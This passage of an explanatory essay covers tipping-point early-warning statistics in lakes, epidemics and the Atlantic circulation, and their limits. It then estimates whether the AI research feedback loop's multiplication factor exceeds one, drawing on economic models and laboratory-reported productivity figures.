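Ordinary fluctuations can resemble the signals, so Carpenter and colleagues tested whether linear processes, which have no tipping points, could explain the chlorophyll readings. They rejected that explanation for the altered lake (p = 0.011) but not for the comparison lake (p = 0.184). They acknowledged that they had created ideal conditions, with slow change, frequent measurements and a second lake exposed to the same weather. Carpenter says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that the method needs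 intense, continuous monitoring.

### Outbreaks below an R of one

A disease with an R below one can persist only if it keeps arriving from animals or other countries. Each imported case starts an outbreak with 1/(1 − R) cases on average, according to *Assessing the Epidemic Potential of RNA and DNA Viruses*. The same geometric series gives the neutron count in a subcritical pile.

Outbreak sizes vary widely around the average. At an R of 0.9 the average outbreak has 10 cases, but if infections follow a Poisson distribution, 41 percent of imported cases infect nobody. A few long chains account for most of the rise in the average, so a health agency would see mostly tiny outbreaks and occasionally a surprisingly large one.

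Brett, Drake and Rohani (2017), in *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases*, worked out how this affects the warning signals. The usual theory assumes many small, symmetrical fluctuations around a steady level, so it fails for an emerging disease, where the number of infected people is often at or near zero and cannot go lower. They used a model that follows individual infections, recoveries and imported cases. The table applies it to a disease that lasts a week on average, with one imported case a week. For these values, 1/(1 − R) equals the average outbreak size, the average number of people infected at any moment and the correlation time in weeks.

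| R | 1/(1 − R) | Variance in number infected | Correlation from week to week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 | 0.95 |

The variance rises faster than in the valley model because the pushes also get stronger, as more infected people produce more chance infections and recoveries. The coefficient of variation, which quadrupled in the yeast, does not change here, so a signal that works for one system can be useless for another even when both slow down.

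The model leaves out immunity and assumes that R changes very slowly. When Brett and colleagues added immunity, the signals stayed similar in large populations, but they barely changed with R in a population of 100 where immunity lasted for years. For each value of R, the researchers calculated the signals from 4,000 weeks (about 77 years) of simulated data.

For childhood diseases, the slow change is often a fall in vaccination, as *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold* explains. A small drop in immunity can be enough to push R above 1. For a disease with an R0 of 15, R is 0.9 when 94 percent of people are immune and 1.05 when 93 percent are.

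### Malaria, mumps and COVID-19

Harris, Hay and Drake (2020), in *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, analyzed monthly malaria cases at a hospital that served two tea plantations. The drug chloroquine had kept malaria mostly under control there, but resistant parasites spread gradually during the 1980s. In April 1993, cases jumped to about two and a half times the highest earlier monthly count. The researchers removed the trend from the preceding 11 years of data and calculated ten statistics in a 40-month window, long enough to smooth out seasonal variation.

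Nine of the ten indicators rose. The correlation between successive months, and the recovery time calculated from it, gave sharply stronger signals two years before the outbreak. The variance did not pass the usual 5 percent significance level until four months before. τ alone is not enough to judge a signal. The average number of cases rose in every window, giving a τ of 1, but its p-value was 0.157, meaning that about one shuffled series in six also reached a τ of 1.

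Three problems weaken these results somewhat. Shuffling the months destroys all correlation between them, including any that was there from the start. A series with steady correlation drifts more than a shuffled one, so the p-values are probably too small. Harris and colleagues also tested ten overlapping statistics on a single resurgence. Finally, they took the month of the outbreak as the moment when R passed one, but a major outbreak can start some time after that, which *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* calls a bifurcation delay. Some of the warning may therefore have come after the threshold, though it would still have been useful to a health agency.

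In *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, Brett and Rohani (2020) trained a learning algorithm on simulated epidemics to recognize the combination of signals that comes before a disease takes hold. The algorithm anticipated the mid-2000s return of mumps in England four years in advance. Mumps suited the method because it returned slowly and in many places, which gave the algorithm several series to learn from at once. Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, still described evidence of critical slowing down in real disease data as scarce.

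COVID-19 was a harder test, because R could pass one within weeks. O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, combined variance, correlation and lopsidedness in daily data from 24 countries. The combination could predict rises in cases, but it worked much better in some waves than in others.

Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, studied second waves in ten places with good data. They estimated afterwards when R had passed one, then checked whether a rising τ in a 14-day window distinguished the days around that date from earlier ones. Their score is the chance that a day near the transition has a higher τ than an earlier day, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the six places where R rose slowly or the fluctuations were close to normal, variance scored 0.67 or 0.71,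 depending on how they removed the trend, and correlation scored about 0.52. In the other four places, variance did worse than guessing.

Even the better scores somewhat overstate the warning, because the days counted as near the transition included several after it. The longest lead was five days, in Luxembourg, which was running more than 70,000 tests a week for about 600,000 people. Both the signal and the transition date came from reported cases, so the reporting lag has to be subtracted from the lead. With a lag of nine or ten days, like the UK's in spring 2020, a signal five days ahead in the data would arrive after R had passed one.

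## When tipping-point warnings fail or mislead

The early-warning signals before second waves of COVID-19 were weak partly because cases took days to be reported. Faster reporting would not fix every failure, because some systems recover from small disturbances as quickly as ever until they tip, and others recover more slowly but never tip.

### Tipping without slowing

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three causes of tipping: a bifurcation, a chance shock, and conditions that change too fast for the system to follow. Only a bifurcation requires the stable state to weaken beforehand.

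If we picture a system as a ball in a valley, a chance shock is an unusual run of pushes that carries the ball over the rim. The valley stays just as steep beforehand, so the ball's earlier movements look normal. Someone who knows the strength of the pushes and the height of the rim can estimate how often this will happen, but not when.

The lake equation, dx/dt = m − x², can show how rapid change tips a system. Suppose that m stays fixed, so the resting point never comes closer to vanishing, but the resting point itself moves upwards at a speed v and the system has to chase it:

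dx/dt = m − (x − vt)²

If y stands for x − vt, this becomes

dy/dt = m − v − y²

which is the lake equation again, with m − v in place of m. While v is below m, the system follows its resting point a little way behind. When v exceeds m, the system cannot keep up and falls away. Yet if the movement stopped at any moment, a system near its resting point would recover at the same rate as always, 2√m. The usual signals can still appear if the speed rises gradually, because the recovery rate during the chase is 2√(m − v). A sudden jump in speed gives no such warning.

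Ashwin and colleagues found the same effect in a simple model of Earth's temperature, in which warming melts ice and the planet then reflects less sunlight. They changed the model's settings between the same starting and final values at two slightly different speeds. At a rate of 0.18 a year, the temperature strayed from its stable level and then returned, but at 0.19 it kept moving away.

Warnings can also fail before an ordinary bifurcation if the parameter driving it changes too quickly. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated the lake equation with m falling quickly from 1 to −1. Even in an average over 10,000 runs, variance and correlation rose steeply only long after m had passed the threshold at zero. The signal was much fainter in single records, which are all that observers of a real system have.

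Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of systems, some approaching a fold and others stationary, to find out how slow the change has to be. In *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, they report that variance and correlation distinguished the two groups only if a system's response time was less than about a tenth of the time over which conditions changed. With a badly chosen window, the limit could fall below a hundredth. They put the time of change at 50 years for today's global warming, so a system would have to respond within about five years. None of the six parts of the climate they list clearly does. The Amazon rainforest takes 50 to 200 years, and the Greenland ice sheet takes at least 1,000.

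Comparing many places at one moment, instead of following one place over time, can extend the limit roughly tenfold if the places fluctuate more or less independently. Clarke and colleagues think this might work for forests, but less well for ocean currents, which move together over large areas.

### Slowing without tipping

A system can also slow down and then recover its speed without any abrupt shift. Consider

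dx/dt = c − 0.1x − x³

where c is an outside condition that slowly rises. This system always has exactly one resting point. As c goes from −1 to 0, the recovery rate at that point falls from about 2.9 to 0.1, so the variance rises about 29-fold. Someone watching would expect a collapse. But as c goes on rising, x moves quickly and smoothly to higher values and recovery speeds up again. If c falls back, x returns along the same path.

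Epidemics provide a milder case. Recovery slows as R approaches one, but if R then settles just above one, the resulting epidemic is small.

Even when slowing comes before an abrupt shift, it cannot show how large the shift will be. Lohmann points out that simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have several stable states, including some in which only the northern or southern part has collapsed. Slowing would look much the same before a partial collapse as before a total one.

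### Changing noise

Stronger random pushes raise the variance even when recovery has not slowed, and weaker ones can hide a real slowing. Morr and colleagues simulated a system approaching a fold while the strength of the pushes, σ, fell from 0.2 to 0.06. In some cases variance fell while correlation rose, and an observer waiting for both to rise would have dismissed the warning. By the variance formula, σ²/(2λ), where λ is the recovery rate, a steady fall in σ throughout the approach would keep variance below its starting level until the system had covered about 99 percent of the distance to the threshold.

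Correlation between successive readings is a misleading warning sign when outside disturbances become more persistent. If spells of unusual weather last longer, for example, each reading of a lake will be more like the one before, even if the lake recovers as fast as before.

Morr and colleagues avoid the confusion by estimating the recovery rate directly and using the scatter of the system's movements to estimate the noise separately. For this simulation they used 1,000 readings in each window, equivalent to 83 years of monthly data.

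Measuring the wrong variable can hide the slowing. In a model of ocean plankton that Morr and colleagues tested, the prey population recovered from disturbances more slowly as the system neared its threshold, but the predator population did not. A common technique, which picks the variable with the largest fluctuations, would have picked the predators.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

A dispute about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation involves all these problems. These currents carry warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back at depth. The water sinks partly because it is salty. If meltwater dilutes it, the circulation weakens and carries less salt north, which weakens the circulation further. Scientists have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, so studies of its stability rely on indirect evidence, such as the sea surface temperature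 south of Greenland.

In 2021 the climate scientist Niklas Boers reported warning signals in eight indicators of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation. Chen and Tung (2023), in *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, replied that the variance in all eight had risen artificially as measurements became more plentiful. Boers's method needs more than 120 years of data, but observations were very sparse before the 1950s, and the dataset fills the gaps with estimates that carry little information about fluctuations. Suppose a temperature has a variance of 1, but ships measure it in only one month out of five and the record uses the long-run average for the other four. The recorded variance is then 0.2, and it rises fivefold once ships measure every month. Chen and Tung also took simulations that contained no warning signals, sampled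 them as sparsely as the real ocean, and found apparent signals. Their reply removes a piece of evidence for a coming collapse, but it does not show that the circulation is stable.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the circulation would collapse. They used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020, minus twice the average global warming, and found that variance and correlation had been above their normal range since about 1970. They then fitted the lake equation with random noise, assuming that the outside condition was worsening at a steady pace. Their April 2023 preprint put the collapse at about 2057 if emissions continued as usual, with a 95 percent range of 2034 to 2128.

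That range comes from simulating the fitted model 1,000 times, so it leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. For example, suppose the recovery rate has fallen by a third over 60 years. In the lake equation, the distance to the threshold is proportional to the square of the recovery rate, so four-ninths of the distance remains and, at the same pace, the system will reach the threshold in 48 years. If the estimate of the present recovery rate is 10 percent too high or too low, the answer changes to 34 or 70 years. Lohmann notes that simple models of the circulation can also lose stability at a different bifurcation, where the recovery rate is proportional to the distance. The same slowing would then leave 120 years instead of 48.

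By Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's figures, the signal is also useful for only a short period. With a 50-year window and conditions changing over 110 years, a rise in variance becomes detectable about 47 years before the threshold. At that point, by their formula, a chance shock would take about half a million years on average to tip the Atlantic circulation. About 16 years before the threshold, the average wait has dropped to 50 years, so a shock may well tip the circulation before it reaches the threshold.

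Boers himself later joined Maya Ben-Yami, Andreas Morr and Sebastian Bathiany in replying to such forecasts with *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major earth system components from historical data*. Later work has mostly strengthened that conclusion. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) tested the usual indicators on 50,000 simulated collapses of the circulation and found that they had no skill 200 years ahead. Clarke and colleagues estimate that the circulation's response time is between 0.3 and 6 times the time over which the climate is changing, well above the limit of a tenth. Lohmann adds that in several climate models the flow of water itself, the most natural thing to measure, shows no warning before it collapses.

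The circulation could still collapse. Lohmann cites current climate models in which it collapses within two centuries as carbon dioxide rises. Those models, and the physics of how salt affects the circulation, are better grounds for concern than the warning signals. The historical record does not support predicting a date for the collapse.

### Testing only the systems that collapsed

Researchers often check whether warning signals appeared before past collapses, such as the ends of ice ages. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this method can make a useless signal look predictive.

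"Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy" compares the mistake of testing warning signals only on past collapses to one made in a Californian criminal case that the state's supreme court reviewed in 1968. An expert had calculated that a random person had a less than one in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit, and the lower court convicted a man who matched. But among millions of people, several might match, so the small chance that an innocent person matches is different from the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Similarly, any given stable system is very unlikely to collapse by chance, but an archive of collapses contains the few that did.

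Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that hovers around 500 and dies out if it falls below about 250. They kept conditions constant, so there was no slowing to detect, but 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, many of these showed rising variance and correlation, as measured by Kendall's τ, while a random sample of all the runs showed no such tendency.

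The false signal appears because a population that falls to the threshold by chance has to fall quickly, through a run of losses, or it would have time to recover. These losses make successive readings similar and pull them far from the average, so both correlation and variance rise in the last window.

These signals should not count as successes, even though the populations did collapse. When the warning appeared, each population still tended strongly to return to its stable level, and a collapse was still unlikely. A forecaster who raised the alarm at every such departure from that level would usually be wrong.

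Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching fold to each of the 266 records. This method raised no false alarms, but they warn that model-fitting is not immune to the error. Experiments with many copies of a system, like the one on yeast, avoid the error because researchers also see the copies that survive. The malaria record from Kericho is more vulnerable because it is a single series that researchers already knew would end in a resurgence.

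### Lake records

The method should work best in shallow lakes, because theory predicts a fold there. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* tested this on plankton records from nine lakes, the earliest starting in 1962. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) first looked for critical transitions, identified by a sudden jump in plankton, a similar jump in response to a small change in conditions, and two distinct levels of abundance. Only four of the 18 records (plant and animal plankton in each lake) qualified, though many others changed abruptly in some other way.

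They then tested each indicator using whichever method of removing trends and seasons worked best for it. Most still did no better than guessing. The best group of indicators combined several species and used a window that lengthened as new data arrived. It was right 59 percent of the time on monthly data and 71 percent on yearly data, but both margins of error included 50 percent. The standard method, with one species and a rolling window, was right only 29 percent of the time on yearly data.

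The test covered only nine lakes, and the researchers call their classification of the transitions a best guess, so some of the indicators' apparent mistakes may be errors in that classification. Other lakes have given clearer warnings. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes sediment from a lake that flickered between clear and murky for years before it turned murky for good, but this is also a record of a lake known to have collapsed.

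### Machine-learned detectors

Several groups have trained neural networks to recognize an approaching transition instead of relying on variance and correlation. Bury and colleagues reported in 2021 that a network trained on simulated systems beat both indicators on other simulations and on a few records of real transitions. O'Brien and colleagues object that researchers have tested most such tools on simulations and a few hand-picked real transitions, which risks the selection error.

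O'Brien and colleagues tested the early-warning tool EWSNet in their lake study. On monthly data, one version correctly classified 92 percent of the records that were heading for a transition but only 20 percent of those that were not. The study had 44 records with a transition and 242 without, so at those rates EWSNet would raise about 234 alarms, and only about 40 would be correct. A version trained on rescaled data showed the reverse pattern and missed 88 percent of the transitions.

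The developers of the detector EWSNet recommend retraining it on data that resemble the system being studied, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do. But suitable training data usually have to come from a model of the system, and O'Brien and colleagues ask whether the detector would then provide any information that the model does not.

The Atlantic forecasts have the same problem. *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024) predicts a collapse between 2040 and 2065 and reports consistent results from four types of data. Three of the four came from models, and the simplest of these models has a fold built in. The network can evidently find a fold where there is one, but researchers still dispute whether the real ocean has one. Learned detectors seem to work best when the target resembles their training data and researchers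 have many series to learn from, as with the return of mumps in England.

### When to trust a signal

Warning signals attracted researchers because they seemed to work without a detailed model of the system. Lohmann describes a catch-22: to know what a signal means, researchers need the very model that they hoped to do without. He recommends trusting one only when data, theory, physical understanding and simulations agree. Together with the failures above, this suggests seven conditions:

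1. Experiments or well-tested models show that the system has a second stable state and that it would reach it through a bifurcation at which recovery slows to nothing.
2. The system responds at least ten times faster than its conditions are changing.
3. Chance shocks are too weak to tip the system long before it reaches the threshold.
4. Observers are measuring the part of the system that slows down.
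5. Each window contains many recovery times and enough readings to distinguish a real rise from chance, and the instruments and their coverage have stayed the same throughout.
6. The random pushes have not changed in strength or persistence, or researchers have estimated those changes separately.
7. Researchers know how often the method raises false alarms, because they have tested it on similar systems that did not tip, and they chose their windows and their way of removing trends before looking at the result.

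## A multiplication factor for AI research

Tipping-point statistics give indirect signs that a system is losing stability. Fermi had a more direct measure, the number of neutrons each generation passed on to the next. In 2026 researchers proposed two similar measures for the AI research loop. Both have a threshold at one, and nobody has yet estimated either well.

### Adding up the feedback

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build their measure from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. If a company makes discoveries 0.6 percent faster when it has 1 percent more researchers, the elasticity of discovery with respect to staff is 0.6.

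The growing quantity in their model is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given standard falls. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. Efficiency feeds back on itself in two ways. In self-feedback, existing algorithms directly affect the search for new ones by providing building blocks but also using up the easiest ideas. In the capability loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then help find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 percent, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

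Progress sustains its own acceleration if

self-feedback + capability loop > 1

The threshold is one because the growth rate is the speed of discovery divided by the efficiency already reached. When efficiency rises by 1 percent and discovery speeds up by 1 percent, the growth rate stays the same and progress is exponential. If discovery speeds up by more, the growth rate rises. With a sum of 1.1, every tenfold gain in efficiency raises the growth rate by about 26 percent, and with a sum of 0.9 it lowers the rate by about 21 percent.

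Below this threshold, AI progress would continue at a falling percentage rate, whereas a chain reaction or an epidemic dies out when its multiplication factor is below one. Companies could keep the rate up by adding people and chips. Other industries have long grown this way. Economists who studied fields from agriculture to semiconductors found self-feedback well below one, so steady progress in those fields has needed ever more research.

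### Fifteen percent a point

To put numbers on their condition, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at one. They also estimate how capability responds to efficiency, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute has added about 6.5 points, and they assume that a 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency would add the same.

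Nobody has measured how much those points raise research effort, so the economists calculate the increase needed for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The 6.5 points would need to raise research effort 2.7-fold as well, or by about 15 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

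Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded, whereas 15 percent a point would give roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated, which would put the true average below 9 percent. They also expect the figure to be rising.

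An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, much as a long window hides a change in an epidemic's R. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A 2026 estimate that covers all stages is tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. The conclusion that the loop's multiplication factor is now below one therefore depends on the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research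 effort, which outsiders cannot observe well.

Another method puts the loop's multiplication factor further below one. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort with respect to any input equals that input's share of spending. Older studies imply that one point on the index is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. Even at 30 percent, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI workers for each point to add 15 percent to research effort. The actual share is unknown, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably low compared with spending on staff and experiments. This method relies on studies of older models and different tasks, so it does not settle the question either.

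In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Most of the missing numbers are in AI companies' records. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, the shares of research spending that go to staff, data, experiments and running AI workers, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The most informative test would be to randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams get and compare their progress, but it would be expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

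### The AI reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the same contest between feedback and difficulty as a ratio, the AI reproduction number:

R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is the gain that a small step in capability could bring to later research, and χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. The hardening of the frontier, σ, is how much harder the same step makes further progress. Suppose a small step could raise research productivity by 6 percent, half of that gain reaches the next system, and the step makes the next improvements 4 percent harder to find. The AI reproduction number is then 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.04 = 0.75, and the effect of the step fades over later development cycles. If the step made improvements only 2 percent harder to find, the number would be 1.5 and the effect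 would grow.

Dividing the strength of the capability loop by one minus the self-feedback puts Cunningham and colleagues' condition in the same form. The estimate of 9 percent a point then corresponds to an AI reproduction number of about 0.56.

The speed of AI progress does not show whether the AI reproduction number is above one. A company that doubles its people and chips may move twice as fast, but in Burtsev's basic model this increases both the feedback and the rate at which research gets harder by the same factor, so their ratio, the reproduction number, stays the same. Progress can also be slow when the number is above one. If a year's progress at the current pace makes further improvement 2.7 times harder, and gains take half a year to feed back, then with a reproduction number of 1.05 a small lead over the expected path would take about 21 years to double.

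The leading companies' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity more than threefold, so acceleration alone is not good evidence that the research loop is speeding up progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI systems can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with about every seven months before. The research loop could have caused that change, but so could new training methods or larger budgets.

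An AI reproduction number above one may also not last. In Burtsev's scenarios, each research paradigm has a ceiling, and hardening increases without limit as capability approaches it. Feedback may overcome the hardening for a while, but the number eventually falls below one, as an epidemic's R does when too few people remain susceptible. A new architecture or scientific idea could raise the ceiling and bring the number back above one.

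Improvements also spread between laboratories. Suppose that a gain at one of three laboratories leads to later gains 0.6 times as large there and 0.25 times as large at each of the other two. Each laboratory's own multiplication factor is below one, but the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. A company that measured only its own loop would wrongly conclude that it was subcritical. In general, the combined factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these transfers, and strong links between laboratories can push it above one even if each laboratory's own factor is below one.

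Burtsev compares three invented networks to show how much sharing advances can matter. In the open network, three laboratories with multiplication factors below one share advances freely. They put 20 percent less effort into research than the laboratories in the closed network, where the leading laboratory has a factor of exactly one and shares little. The open network still reaches his mark for general AI slightly sooner, and then takes 2.8 years to reach the mark for superhuman AI, compared with 6.1 years in the closed network. These figures depend on transfer rates that he made up.

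### Large speed-ups below one

The table gives Burtsev's main scenarios, which differ only in the gain a. He places general AI halfway to the ceiling and superhuman AI four-fifths of the way. He sets the pace so that, without feedback, general AI arrives after 24 years, roughly in line with expert surveys. The peak values of the AI reproduction number follow from his formula.

| Gain a | Peak AI reproduction number | Years to general AI | Years to superhuman AI |
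|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a gain of 0.5, the multiplication factor stays well below one, but superhuman AI arrives 22 years earlier. With a gain of 2.8, the factor peaks at 0.99. With a gain of 3, it rises above one only briefly and falls back well before general AI, yet the wait for general AI drops by almost half. Without the feedback delay, research four-fifths of the way to the ceiling would run more than seven times as fast as it would at the same point without AI's help. Progress would still be slowing, because improvements there would be 25 times harder to find than at the start.

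A subcritical AI loop therefore resembles a subcritical pile with a neutron source. Human work and growth in chips are the source, and the loop multiplies their effect. If Cunningham and colleagues' three terms stayed constant at a combined strength of 0.56, AI feedback would eventually multiply the growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. That would be a large change, but progress would return to a slower pace if human work and chips stopped growing.

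### Returns to software research

The estimates so far are for today's loop, in which people still do much of the work. Researchers at Forethought have asked what would happen if AI did all of it while the supply of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when total research input doubles. The threshold is again one, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains.

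Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), compared software progress with growth in the number of human researchers. They found that software had improved faster than the research effort grew, so r was probably above one. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), tried to correct such estimates for conditions after full automation. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimated a probability of about 60 percent that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

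Their median r involves a good deal of judgement. They started from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They multiplied this by two because more efficient training also allows more capable models, and raised the result to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be designing algorithms for ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030. The factor of two was a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using the lower figure would have put the median r almost exactly at one.

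The Forethought median of 1.2 is consistent with the figure of 0.56 for today's loop. Once AI does all the research, every software improvement raises the whole supply of research labour, whereas today AI helps with only part of the work. On these estimates, the multiplication factor might pass one between now and full automation, but neither calculation shows when.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r matters less at first than the jump in speed when AI takes over research. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, and they estimate that software progress would then speed up 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8. Under their median assumptions, each doubling of software would take about 5 percent longer than the last if r were 0.8, and about 3 percent less time if r were 1.2. Software has recently doubled about every three months,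 so ten doublings take two and a half years. After an eightfold jump, they would take less than five months even with r at 0.8, ignoring any limit on software progress.

Revenue from AI systems creates another loop by funding more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the research loop. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors led to infinite growth in the model within six years. The economic loop could therefore raise the total multiplication factor above one when the software loop alone falls short, though it would be slower because it requires building chip factories and power stations.

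### The sceptical case

Sceptics doubt that more AI labour would increase research by the same proportion. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu give the main argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, so the outcome depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is below one, computing power limits research, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if self-feedback alone exceeded one, and in that case a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

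In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, AI multiplies labour 900-fold. If labour and computing power count equally at the start, research effort rises 30-fold with an elasticity of substitution of one, which they assume, but less than doubles with an elasticity of 0.5. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in relative prices, and Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments.

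Some algorithms may also need larger machines to be useful. One study found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this gap is inherent to the algorithms, progress would stall without more chips. The gap may instead reflect what researchers chose to work on while their machines kept growing, in which case AI systems confined to a fixed number of chips might find better small-scale methods.

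AI may also accelerate only part of the work. If training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, total efficiency not quite doubles. Such gains would speed up progress only until the other process used most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results are easy to check, as in speeding up code, than in designing new architectures. Algorithmic efficiency could even accelerate while most other skills, and the economy, improved at their usual pace.

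In an experiment at METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, whereas human researchers kept making progress at about $2,500 per 1 percent improvement. This supports the idea that agents soon exhaust the easy gains, but the agents' results come from a single run on one task.

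In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, calls the likely result "lossy" improvement. He argues that agents are good at improving one number at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A person can usefully direct three or four agents, but few could think up 300 tasks for agents every day, and similar agents tend to propose similar solutions. Managers must also decide who gets the most expensive computers. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In Burtsev's terms, these frictions lower the share of each gain that gets through. But the gains could grow faster than that share falls, so friction alone doesn't show that the AI reproduction number will stay below one.

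Uncertainty this large can be a reason to prepare as well as to doubt. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats the evidence for a software-driven explosion as preliminary but argues that governments should urgently prepare for one, because the stakes are high and there may be little time to act. Szilard reasoned similarly when Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at ten percent.

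### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much its own AI contributes to its research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's products and systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the estimated gain was fourfold, but the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

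The gains on defined tasks are larger. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as gains in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original program is.

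Claude's judgement has improved less clearly. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, compared the suggestions with what the researchers had done. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

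OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests its researchers find the models valuable, but the share could still be far below half, since a rise from 0.1 to 10 percent would be a 100-fold increase.

All these figures are about the potential gain from AI, and sometimes only the amount of work it does. They are much weaker evidence of how much of that gain reaches the next system, or how quickly further progress gets harder. The clearest sign in Anthropic's account of how much gets through is a new bottleneck in code review, where people can't keep up with the code Claude now produces.

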